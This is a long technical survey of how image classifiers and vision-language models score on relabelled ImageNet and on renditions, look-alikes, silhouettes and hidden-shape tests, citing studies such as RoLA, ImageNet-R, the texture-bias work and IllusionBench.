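Volkov and colleagues, from the same group in Prague, published labels for all 50,000 validation pictures in August 2026. They found several valid labels in 33.3% of the pictures and none in 3.8%, and they judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. This time they left pictures without a valid label out of the scoring instead of counting any answer as correct. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's score still rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's stayed at 91.3–91.4%. The earlier pattern therefore remains under the stricter scoring, though an independent group has yet to confirm it.

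GPT-5.4's lower score doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-4o at recognizing images. Volkov and colleagues used only the open-world task, on which GPT-4o had also done worse than when given a list, and they included the wildlife.

The August paper also compares the new labels with earlier relabellings, including the one in *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). The last column of the table gives the gap on nearly the same pictures under the 2026 labels.

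| Earlier labels | Pictures | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 | Gap | Gap, 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 77.53% | 91.39% | 13.86 | 13.74 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 78.20% | 96.34% | 18.14 | 13.79 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 73.85% | 84.70% | 10.85 | 13.65 |

All three groups set out to fix the same flaws, but the gap between the two models varies by more than seven points depending on whose labels are used. The 18-point gap may be partly because Shankar and colleagues reviewed only answers that ImageNet classifiers had given, and EVA-02 is more likely than GPT-5.4 to answer like one of those classifiers.

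The August annotators also found several valid labels for an image more often than any of these earlier groups did. Based on their labels, a viewer who named one of the valid objects at random would match the original label only about 72% of the time, instead of 90%. EVA-02 scores 91%, far above that, so it must be using something beyond recognition to choose among the objects, whether their prominence or the original annotators' habits.

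Annotators sometimes guess the reference label from context, just as a classifier does when it relies on the background. Volkov and colleagues show two pictures of white cream on skin. They labelled one "sunscreen" because the woman is on a beach in a bikini, and took the other for body paint because of the stripes on the face and what looks like a festival in the background. They admit that both pictures could show either one.

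Volkov and colleagues also estimated label errors in other test sets that use ImageNet's categories. They took pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a CLIP-type model gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer disagreed with the reference label. This happened 13.4% of the time on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and 4.7% of the time on ImageNet with the new labels. They treat the difference, about 2,900 drawings, as a lower bound on the number of wrong labels. But this assumes that the two models make the same mistakes no more often on drawings than on photographs, which is doubtful because drawings are hard for models to classify. The same problem affects the estimate for ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a classifier had got them wrong. Some of the supposed label errors in both sets may be mistakes that the two models share.

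Volkov and colleagues also scored the pictures with special marks separately. On 284 pictures where a viewer has to read text to identify the object, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, compared with 77.9% on all pictures with one valid label. The need to read text was one of the difficulties that the ImageNet organisers had noticed in GoogLeNet's errors in 2014. On 410 pictures of toys, drawings, sculptures and other renditions, every model did worse than on all single-label pictures. The drop was 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet categories, 4.2 for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. With only 410 pictures, chance could easily explain GPT-5.4's drop but not EfficientNetV2's.

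These scores measure whether a model recognises what an object represents, but not whether it can tell a toy cat from a live one, because "tabby cat" is the correct answer for both.

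## Telling a statue, toy or drawing from the real thing

A captioning program from Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's group described a photograph of an equestrian statue as a man riding a horse. Li, who led the ImageNet project, showed this well-known mistake and others in a TED talk. PetaPixel's *How Humans Are Teaching Computers To See and Understand Photos* introduced the talk to photographers in March 2015.

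Its training makes the mistake easy to understand. Stanford's engineering school explains that Li's team used tens of thousands of scenes, each with a short description such as "girl rides on horse in field". A program trained this way learns which arrangements of shapes go with which words. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a similar system at Microsoft, which might link the word "riding" to pictures of a person on top of a horse. An equestrian statue has the same arrangement of shapes as a real person on a horse.

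The caption correctly identified the man, the horse and the relationship between them, but left out that they were a statue. Naming what an object depicts and recognising that it is a depiction are separate abilities, and a program can have one without the other. A classifier has to ignore the bronze to label a bronze horse "horse", but has to notice it to tell the statue from a live horse. Training a network to give an object the same name whatever its material may even teach it to discard the evidence that the object isn't real.

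### Naming the horse in any material

ImageNet gives classifiers little practice with depictions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." The rule allows photographs of statues but excludes most drawn, sewn or painted depictions.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kind of picture that ImageNet had discouraged. They searched mainly on Flickr, adding words such as "sculpture", "toy", "plush object", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo" to the names of ImageNet categories. Online workers kept the pictures that matched the search, such as actual cartoons of lighthouses for "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students then removed any with a wrong label or more than one label. The test, ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), has 30,000 pictures from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000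 categories. The researchers preferred categories that people often depict, such as strawberries rather than radiators. They also wanted every mistake to be glaring. Using all 1,000 categories would have required annotators to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

They first tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on ImageNet. Its top-1 error was 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 categories and 63.9% on the renditions. They then tried several ways of improving it:

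| Network and training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| + about ten times as many labelled pictures | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| + adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| + style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

The methods that helped most changed how the training photographs looked. Style transfer repaints them in the style of artworks. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each photograph through a second network, built to clean up or compress images, and disturbs that network's calculations so that the output is distorted. Even classifiers trained with the best combination of methods misclassified more than half of the renditions.

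The gap between the table's two columns can mislead. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to fool the network, has the smallest gap, at 43.5 points, because it made the network much worse on photographs. It also had the highest error on renditions.

Training on ten times as much labelled data made almost no difference, but Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that training on about a billion Instagram pictures could help. They pointed out that Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excludes. This suggests that the kind of picture matters more than the number, and later evidence mostly supports that.

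ImageNet-R gives one score for plush toys, tattoos and sculptures combined, so it cannot show how well networks recognize statues in particular. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test made only of drawings. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 category names, and restricted the results to black and white. They took 100 results per category and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand. If fewer than 50 remained, they filled the gap by flipping and rotating some of the remaining pictures. The test therefore has 50,000 pictures, 50 per category, but fewer distinct drawings.

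AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, gave the correct label as its top prediction for 12.0% of the sketches and included it in its top five for 24.8%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top prediction is right a little more than half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed the gap to the network's dependence on texture and other small details, much of which a pencil sketch lacks. To reduce that dependence, they attached small classifiers that each predicted the label from one patch of the picture, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail while still labeling the whole picture correctly.

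This raised the accuracy only to 13.1%, but it changed which sketches the network recognised. The new version got 1,617 right that AlexNet had missed, and missed 1,098 that AlexNet had got right. It recognised a stethoscope that AlexNet had labelled a hook, perhaps because of the curved tube, but it mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles.

Wang and colleagues also used an older collection that shows seven kinds of thing in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on three of these styles and test it on the fourth. AlexNet scored 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.0% on sketches. The high score on photographs is expected, since AlexNet had already been trained on ImageNet. But it got nearly half the sketches wrong even after training on the same seven kinds of thing in the other three styles, so training on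 some styles carries over only partly to others.

### How CLIP-type models recovered

CLIP-type models, which learn from pictures and captions on the internet, do much better on these tests. They are also better on ordinary photographs than many older networks, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = a_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(a_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

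Here $a_{\text{new}}(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the new test, and $a_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)$ is its accuracy on ImageNet. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy expected on the new test from an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet score as $f$. In an invented example, ImageNet-trained networks that score 76% on ImageNet usually get 40% on a set of drawings. A CLIP-type model that also scores 76% on ImageNet but gets 60% on the drawings has an effective robustness of 20 points.

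Radford and colleagues used CLIP "zero-shot", giving it the names of the categories but no labelled ImageNet pictures to learn from. This reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven new tests, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, by up to 75%. A cut of that size would shrink ResNet-50's 56-point gap on ImageNet-R to 14 points. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) compared CLIP and two similar families of models with 200 ImageNet-trained networks. The zero-shot models had clearly higher effective robustness, and the more accurate ones were also more robust.

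CLIP's advantage could come from its training method, which matches pictures with sentences, or from its training pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) helps to separate the two because it includes CLIP-type models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a collection of ImageNet pictures with accompanying text. These models, which combined CLIP's method with ImageNet's pictures, had no effective robustness. Like ordinary ImageNet classifiers, they typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the new tests. This is strong evidence that the method alone isn't enough and that the variety of the pictures matters.

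Further training on ImageNet can undo the benefit. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled pictures, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the other tests fell slightly. They found that training on a few labelled examples per category reduced effective robustness, and training on the full set removed nearly all of it.

CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test, while a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels did better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training pictures and found almost none that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of networks failing on unfamiliar pictures, and instead avoids it by training on so many kinds of picture that few are unfamiliar. On this view, CLIP recognises an embroidered horse because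 the internet has many pictures of embroidered animals, and it could still fail on a new kind of depiction.

Copies of the test pictures in the training data are a less likely explanation. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points. But their search wouldn't count a different drawing of the same animal in the same style, and the training data must contain many of those.

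A somewhat different test gives mixed support to the idea that varied training pictures matter most. For *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) collected 8,060 pictures from web searches and image generators, picking odd ones, including drawings and objects made of unusual materials. Ten ImageNet classifiers had an average top-1 accuracy of about 30%. The best of them, which was first trained on Instagram pictures, scored around 60%, about 20 points more than the runner-up. But Borji also tested a Swin Transformer, a variant of the vision transformer, and it reached 58.2%, so training on social media pictures may not be the only way to reach that accuracy.

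CLIP-type models were still ahead in September 2026. *IronViT* (2026) compares recent models on ImageNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two related tests. PE-Core and SigLIP2, both trained directly on pictures with text, had the best zero-shot averages. An average over five tests is only weak evidence of how well a model handles renditions in particular. The closest result for a vision-language model is GPT-5.4's small drop on the renditions that Volkov and colleagues marked in ImageNet.

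Naming the thing depicted has therefore become much easier for programs since 2019. None of these tests, however, asks whether the horse is alive.

### A test that accepts both answers

The largest category in Borji's collection is "person", with 1,217 pictures, including figures made of wire, clay and matches. Since ImageNet has no "person" label, Borji tested three object detectors instead. A detector succeeded if it drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The detector from OpenCV, a free software library, succeeded on 5% of the pictures, one from the Chinese company MEGVII on about 16%, and Microsoft's on 27.4%.

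These low scores mostly reflect figures that the detectors missed, which is the opposite of the mistake in Li's talk. Missing them is correct for some purposes. For example, a car can safely ignore a man made of matches, but the test counts this as a failure. The category also mixes made figures with pictures of actual people, so the scores don't show how much worse the detectors were on the made figures.

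Microsoft's detector has labels for "bronze sculpture", "sculpture", "doll" and "snowman". Borji accepted any of these as correct, as well as "person". A detector that labels a bronze statue of a man "person" would therefore get the same score as one that labels it "sculpture", although only the second identifies it correctly. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a detector detects human figures. Testing whether it can tell people from statues would require counting "person" and "sculpture" separately.

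### Real or look-alike

*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, November 2025) tests whether models can tell look-alikes from real things, though not for people. It introduces RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), a collection of about 1,200 pictures, roughly 700 of look-alikes and 500 of real things. The pictures cover twelve animals, from cats to scorpions, as well as bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and chance patterns that resemble something. The researchers varied materials, colours, viewpoints and lighting so that a classifier couldn't rely on cues such as alligator statues being green.

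They tested CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that represents each picture by 512 numbers. It received two sentences about each picture, for example "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog". The program already knew the category and only had to choose between the two. With $e(x)$ for the embedding of picture $x$, and $t_y(c)$ for the embedding of the sentence of type $y$ (real or look-alike) about category $c$, the answer is

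$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y} \frac{e(x) \cdot t_y(c)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert t_y(c) \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

With this pair of sentences, the best the researchers found, the model was right 81% of the time. When they kept the look-alike sentence but replaced the other with the bare word "dog", accuracy dropped to 58%. Answering "look-alike" every time would also score about 58%, because that is the share of look-alikes in the collection.

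Cohen and colleagues then looked for the distinction in the picture embeddings themselves. For each category $k$, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes and those of the real things, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k}$$

The result is a direction that leads from real dogs to toy and painted dogs, for instance. To test one category, they averaged the directions of all the others:

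$$\hat{d}^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq k} d_i$$

where $K$ is the number of categories, here 16. The direction for judging dogs therefore comes from the other 15 categories and from no pictures of dogs. If it still works on dogs, then "not real" must look partly the same for dogs, spiders and cars.

This invented example uses embeddings of only two numbers. Real dogs average (0.8, 0.2) and look-alike dogs (0.7, 0.6), a difference of (−0.1, 0.4). Real horses average (0.5, 0.1) and look-alike horses (0.6, 0.5), a difference of (0.1, 0.4). The mean of the two differences gives the direction (0, 0.4). To judge a picture of a spider, the program multiplies its embedding by this direction, number by number, and adds the products. An embedding of (0.6, 0.7) gives 0.28 and one of (0.7, 0.2) gives 0.08. With a threshold of 0.2, the program labels the first spider a look-alike and the second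 real.

On RoLA, the direction alone was right 87.8% of the time, without any sentence. The researchers also mixed it into the sentences:

$$\tilde{p}_{\text{look-alike}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{look-alike}} + \alpha\,\hat{d}^{(-k)}, \qquad \tilde{p}_{\text{real}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{real}} - \alpha\,\hat{d}^{(-k)}$$

where $p$ is the embedding of the original sentence and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the direction to mix in.

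| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "look-alike" | about 58% |
| One sentence with a threshold | 69% |
| Best pair of sentences | 81% |
| Direction alone | 87.8% |
| The same pair of sentences, shifted | 89% |
| Best result for any shifted pair | 94% |
| One shifted sentence with a threshold | about 95% |

Accuracy was highest at an $\alpha$ of about 0.75, which puts three quarters of the weight on the direction and one quarter on the sentence. CLIP's picture embeddings thus contain much of the information needed to tell a toy dog from a real one, but comparing them with ordinary sentences uses that information poorly. One likely reason is that CLIP learned language from captions, and captions of dog photos rarely mention that the dog is real.

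### How far to trust the 95%

Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and step sizes and reported the best ones, possibly choosing them on the same pictures they scored. This probably added little to the scores, because they had only one or two numbers to tune on a large set. The single unshifted sentence also had a tuned threshold, and it never got beyond 69%. The paper gives the best pair's step size as 0.4 in one table and 0.04 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out which is right.

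It is less clear what the direction detects. It may partly separate studio pictures from nature pictures, because toys and drawings often have blank backgrounds, while live animals tend to be outdoors among leaves and grass. Varying the colours and materials of the look-alikes doesn't remove this difference. A direction that relied on it would also carry over from dogs to spiders and do well on RoLA. Garden statues on a lawn and live animals against a white wall would be a better test, because the background would suggest the wrong answer.

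Even a true accuracy of 95% could be disappointing in use, because real photo collections rarely contain more look-alikes than real things. Suppose a library has 10,000 horse pictures, 100 of which show statues, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would find 95 of the statues but also label 495 of the 9,900 live horses as statues, so about five out of six pictures labeled as statues would show live horses.

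The researchers also tested the direction in searches of Conceptual 12M, about 12 million captioned web pictures, and asked online workers to judge the top five results for each category. When the query was only the category name, 23.1% of the results showed a real example. Adding "a photo of a real" raised this to 66.3%, and shifting that sentence along the direction raised it to 83.3%. Searches for look-alikes improved less, from 45.5% to 60.0% with the sentence that had worked best for classification. Cohen and colleagues point to the greater variety of look-alikes, which seems right, since a cartoon pig and a marble pig look very different from each other.

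The margins of error published for these searches, mostly around five points, seem too small. They are the size expected from about 400 separate judgements, but each query produced only 80 pictures (five for each of 16 categories), and five workers judged each picture. The real margins are probably about twice as wide. The improvement from 66.3% to 83.3% is still larger than the wider margins, but some of the smaller gains for look-alikes may not be.

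A captioning experiment comes closest to the equestrian statue. Cohen and colleagues used a program that writes captions from CLIP embeddings, and added or subtracted the direction before it started writing. For one picture of a spider, the original caption was about a spider's web. Adding the direction changed the caption to "This is a sculpture of a spider", while subtracting it produced a caption about a jumping spider. For a photograph of a real cat, they pushed the caption as far as "Cat in a pot ceramic cat".

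The direction controls what the caption says, whether or not it is true. Adding the direction to every picture might have made Li's program mention a statue, but the program would also have described living riders as statues. A useful captioning program would have to determine whether a picture shows a real thing before describing it.

RoLA also has no category for people, the case that matters most for safety. Real people may be harder than real dogs to tell from likenesses, because mannequins and wax figures wear real clothes and stand in ordinary rooms. But they may be easier, because the internet has many pictures of people and statues with captions that say which is which. The small CLIP model dates from 2021, so its errors don't show how a vision-language model of late 2026 would answer if asked whether a rider was bronze.

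### Look-alikes that nobody made

Some look-alikes are accidental, such as a face in the front of a car or in a wall socket. Seeing a familiar thing in a chance pattern is called pareidolia, and people often experience it without being fooled for long. In experiments that Cohen and colleagues summarise, people searching a display found real faces fastest, chance faces next and ordinary objects slowest. Brain recordings suggest this is because the brain first responds to a chance face much as it does to a real one, then corrects itself within about a quarter of a second.

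A person therefore sees the face and knows almost at once that it isn't one. Many programs do only one of these. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected about 5,000 pictures of chance faces and found a large gap between what people saw in them and what face detectors found. According to Cohen and colleagues, further training on a small number of animal faces closed roughly half of this gap. A detector trained only on human faces had presumably learned too narrow a range of faces to detect one in a socket.

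Whether a detector should label an electrical socket as a face depends on its use. A phone camera that focuses on a socket has made a mistake, but a program that describes pictures to blind people would ideally mention both the socket and its resemblance to a face. A detector that can only output "face" or "no face" can't report both.

RoLA puts chance patterns in the same class as toys, statues and drawings, and gives one accuracy for all of them. The prompt "A photo of a dog pareidolia", paired with the usual sentence for real dogs, got only 59%, partly because "pareidolia" describes few of the pictures in the class. A plush dog, for example, isn't pareidolia. The word is also rare in everyday captions. The low score therefore doesn't show that CLIP is bad at recognising chance patterns.

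### A bottle on a screen

Mistaking a picture for a real object has more obvious consequences when a program controls a machine. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PointVLA* with two robot arms that pack laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt into a box. The arms use a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model with an added part that turns pictures and instructions into movements.

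The researchers replaced the real detergent with a screen on the belt showing a photograph of it. Anyone standing beside the belt could see the difference, but to the camera above, the photograph looked very much like a real bottle. OpenVLA and DexVLA, two models that use ordinary camera images, both reached for it. DexVLA closed its gripper on nothing and, with the photograph still in view, tried repeatedly.

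Li and colleagues had also built a third model, PointVLA, which is DexVLA with an additional input from a depth camera that measures how far away each visible point is. With that input, the robot left the screen alone. Because the two models are otherwise so similar, the comparison is good evidence that depth made the difference. OpenVLA's failure is harder to interpret because the model also did poorly at the normal task with real detergent, completing even the first step in only three of 11 attempts.

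The experiment leaves open whether DexVLA's vision-language part could recognise a screen, because the robot had learned to pack bottles and nobody asked it whether the bottle was real. CLIP's picture embeddings separated real things from look-alikes better than its sentences did, and a similar clue could exist inside DexVLA without affecting its movements. Applying the RoLA method to DexVLA's embeddings of the screen and of a real bottle could test this.

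Depth sensing also solves only part of the problem. A depth camera can distinguish a bottle shown on a screen from a real one because the screen is flat. The same method would work for posters and for the pictures of people that have confused some systems in public places. It wouldn't help with a mannequin, an empty display bottle or a bronze rider, which all take up as much space as the real thing.

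## Recognising spotlights, shadows and outlines

A photograph labelled "spotlight" in ImageNet may not show the lamp, or the lamp may be so bright that the camera records only glare. In the middle of the glare, every pixel's red, green and blue values are at or near their maximum of 255. This leaves a white patch with no edges or texture, so a convolutional filter has almost nothing to match. The other evidence is a beam in the smoke or a bright circle on the floor.

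The circle of light cast by a spotlight doesn't show the lamp's shape. A shadow or an outline keeps some of the object's shape, which is how people recognise the child on the swing in the 2014 audit. A classifier may still label spotlights correctly by learning that images of dark stages with bright patches tend to have the label "spotlight".

Most experiments in this area use objects whose shape is intact but whose surface is missing or misleading. Researchers began them because they suspected that classifiers depend on surfaces much more than people do.

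### Smooth objects in the 2014 results

The ImageNet contest gave an early hint of this. For each label, Russakovsky and colleagues took the highest accuracy that any entry reached between 2012 and 2014, allowing five guesses per picture. That accuracy was 100% for 121 of the 1,000 labels, but only 59.0% for the hardest one. The hardest labels included metallic or see-through objects, such as hooks and water bottles, as well as velvet and restaurants.

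These figures are inflated because they take the best of many entries for each label, which favours lucky results. The test set had about 100 pictures per label, so chance alone could move the 59% by ten points either way.

The organisers also had people rate how textured each kind of object is. A punching bag, for example, has no texture, a horse has a little and a sheep has more. Small objects are somewhat harder to recognise, so the organisers matched the groups for average object size in the picture. Accuracy was then 90.5% on untextured objects and 94.6% on lightly textured ones, so the error rate was almost twice as high on untextured objects. Man-made things were harder than natural ones overall (92.8% against 97.0%) and tend to have less texture, but the gap between untextured and lightly textured objects remained within each category.

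This is only a correlation. Untextured objects might be harder for some other reason, perhaps because they reflect their surroundings and look different in every photograph. The ratings also applied to labels, not individual pictures, so a lamp lost in glare got the same texture rating as any other lamp. A better test is to change an object's surface while keeping its shape the same.

### Silhouettes, outlines and glass animals

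Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) did this in several ways in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19. Half of the objects were animals and half were man-made, and they checked that people could name them easily. The table shows the results for VGG-19, the better of the two.

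| Picture | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette filled with another object's texture | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Glass figurine | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawing | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouette on white | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| White silhouette on black | – | 7 of 40 |
| Red silhouette on white | – | 9 of 40 |

In the pictures with swapped textures, VGG-19's first guess matched the texture only four times out of 40, so it was not simply naming the texture instead of the shape. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top three guesses were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", which fit neither the aeroplane nor the otter. The right shape was among its top five guesses for seven of 20 man-made objects, compared with one of 20 animals.

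The glass figurines are depictions as well as tests of shape. VGG-19's top label for a glass goose was "web site", and for a glass polar bear it was "can opener". The model's labels for one glass grand piano included the correct one, so Baker and colleagues tested five more glass pianos, but the correct label didn't appear for any of them.

The silhouettes give the clearest evidence because the researchers showed the same 40 shapes in different forms. When they reduced the black silhouettes to outlines, the number that VGG-19 recognised within five guesses fell from 20 to three, although each object's boundary was unchanged. Changing the colour also made recognition worse. When the cannon was red, the guesses included "fire engine". A person would see that the uniform red gives no useful information about the object's colour, and would rely on the shape.

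Baker and colleagues suggest that black silhouettes were easier for the networks to recognise because the training photographs include objects in front of a sunset or a bright lamp, which look nearly black. If so, ordinary photographs taken against the light were among the easier spotlight-type cases for these networks.

Half of the silhouettes is also far too many to recognise by luck with 1,000 possible labels, so the networks must have learned something about shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had gone further, arguing in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained only on photographs become sensitive to shape in much the way people are. According to Baker and colleagues, the networks in that study recognised 80–90% of a set of coloured drawings, about 70% of them without colour and about 40% as black silhouettes. The two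 groups therefore had similar results for silhouettes but interpreted them differently.

Baker and colleagues tested whether VGG-19 used whole shapes or only pieces of them. They took six silhouettes that the network had recognised, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged their parts. This kept most of the small curves and corners but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-19 still had the right label among its five guesses for five of the six. Ten students who saw each picture for one second identified about 28% of the scrambled silhouettes, according to the results for individual objects (the paper's text says 23%). They recognised about 97% of unscrambled silhouettes. The researchers then kept the overall shapes of the six original silhouettes but gave them saw-toothed edges. The network failed to recognise these, but people had no difficulty.

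The experiment is good evidence that VGG-19 relied heavily on local pieces of outline. It also explains why man-made things were easier to recognise, since a hammer's claw identifies it, while one animal's leg looks much like another's. The paper's stronger conclusion, that such networks have no access to global shape, is harder to accept. Scrambling the parts cut the probability the network gave to the correct labels by more than half, so their arrangement did affect the result. Six pictures that the researchers had chosen because the network already recognised them are also too few to support a general claim about global shape.

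### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture by using style transfer to make 1,280 pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known picture shows a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this picture.

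People and networks chose from the same 16 categories, and the researchers grouped each network's 1,000 labels to match. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, and had 1.5 seconds to click on an answer. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. They had checked that all four networks recognised the original objects and textures separately, so a network that ignored the cat's shape could still recognise an ordinary cat.

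The measure of interest is the share of shape choices:

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures, and 20 of its answers match the shape, 60 match the texture and 20 match neither. Its shape share is 20 out of 80, or 25%, because the formula ignores the 20 that match neither.

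| Viewer | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The gap in shape share between people and networks is very large, but a viewer can have a high shape share while recognising few of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues say that both people and networks found a substantial fraction of them hard to recognise. Shape share also depends heavily on the choice of pictures, as Baker and colleagues' swapped textures show. With five first guesses for shape and four for texture, VGG-19 would have a shape share of 56%, higher than that of VGG-16, a very similar network. Nine pictures are too few for a reliable percentage, but one likely reason for the difference is that Baker and colleagues pasted each texture inside a sharp outline on a plain background, whereas style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture,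 including the background, and blurs the boundary.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share was 81%, compared with 22% for the same network design trained on the original pictures.

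Ordinary ImageNet doesn't teach networks much about shape because they can identify many of its pictures from small patches of texture, such as fur, feathers or metal. A network limited to patches nine pixels across, too small to show a whole object, still had the right label among its five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, it managed only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a full ResNet-50.

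A classifier can prefer shape without being good at recognising it. Training on the repainted pictures made ResNet-50 more resistant to almost every distortion the researchers tried, but less resistant to blurring. This seems odd, because blurring removes fine texture and leaves the broad shape, which is what a shape-based classifier should need. The researchers thought this might be because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. In Hendrycks and colleagues' later tests on renditions, style transfer helped ResNet-50 only a little.

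### Shapes made of scenery

A vision-language model can name both the texture and the shape in a picture. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) built a test called IllusionBench around this possibility in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They also wanted the pictures to look more like real scenes than a cat with elephant skin does.

The researchers began with a plain black-and-white picture of a shape, such as an animal, and a written description of a scene, such as a medieval village. An image generator then drew the village so that its buildings and shadows formed the animal. They did this for 11 kinds of scene and three sets of shapes: everyday objects, company logos and small icons. The collection has more than 32,000 pictures. Sixty people checked random samples and recognised between 95.6% and 97.2% of the shapes.

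The fourteen models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and several versions of the open model LLaVA. Most named the right shape in only 10–30% of the pictures. The icons came in six categories, such as "animal" and "vehicle", so random guessing would be right 17% of the time, and some models may have done little better. Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene than the shape.

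Hemmat and colleagues first checked that the models could recognise the plain shapes, and they scored each model only on the logos it recognised, so unfamiliarity with the shapes doesn't explain the results. They warn against comparing the models' scores directly with those of the human participants, who had read an introduction to the task and seen worked examples. That preparation probably explains part of the gap, but a few examples are unlikely to account for most of a difference of 65 points or more.

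The wording of the question could also make the test harder. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a larger collection of tests, reuses the icon pictures. Its prompt states that elements of the background form an icon, then gives one list of answers that mixes the six kinds of icon with the 11 scenes. A picture may plainly show an ocean, and "ocean" is on the list, so a model that gives that answer when asked for the icon may have misread the question rather than missed the shape.

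Vision-language models also have trouble with undisguised shapes. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a test of whether a model can pick the picture showing the same three-dimensional shape as a reference picture. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families did much worse than people at matching shapes, and abstract shapes were especially difficult for them.

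### Shrinking the picture

People often find a hidden shape by squinting or stepping back. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tried to do the same for vision-language models. Their test, HC-Bench, has 112 generated pictures, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object, such as a face in a landscape. They asked each model what the picture showed and whether it contained anything hidden. If the answer was wrong, they asked a question that gave the solution away, such as whether the picture contained a cat silhouette.

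They then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels across and asked the models again. The table shows six of the 11 models, with the score for words before the score for objects.

| Model | Full size | Full size, with the answer suggested | Shrunken picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% / 0% | 1.8% / 3.6% | 98.2% / 100% |
| Grok 3 | 0% / 5.4% | 0% / 8.9% | 98.2% / 100% |
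| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 91.1% / 98.2% |
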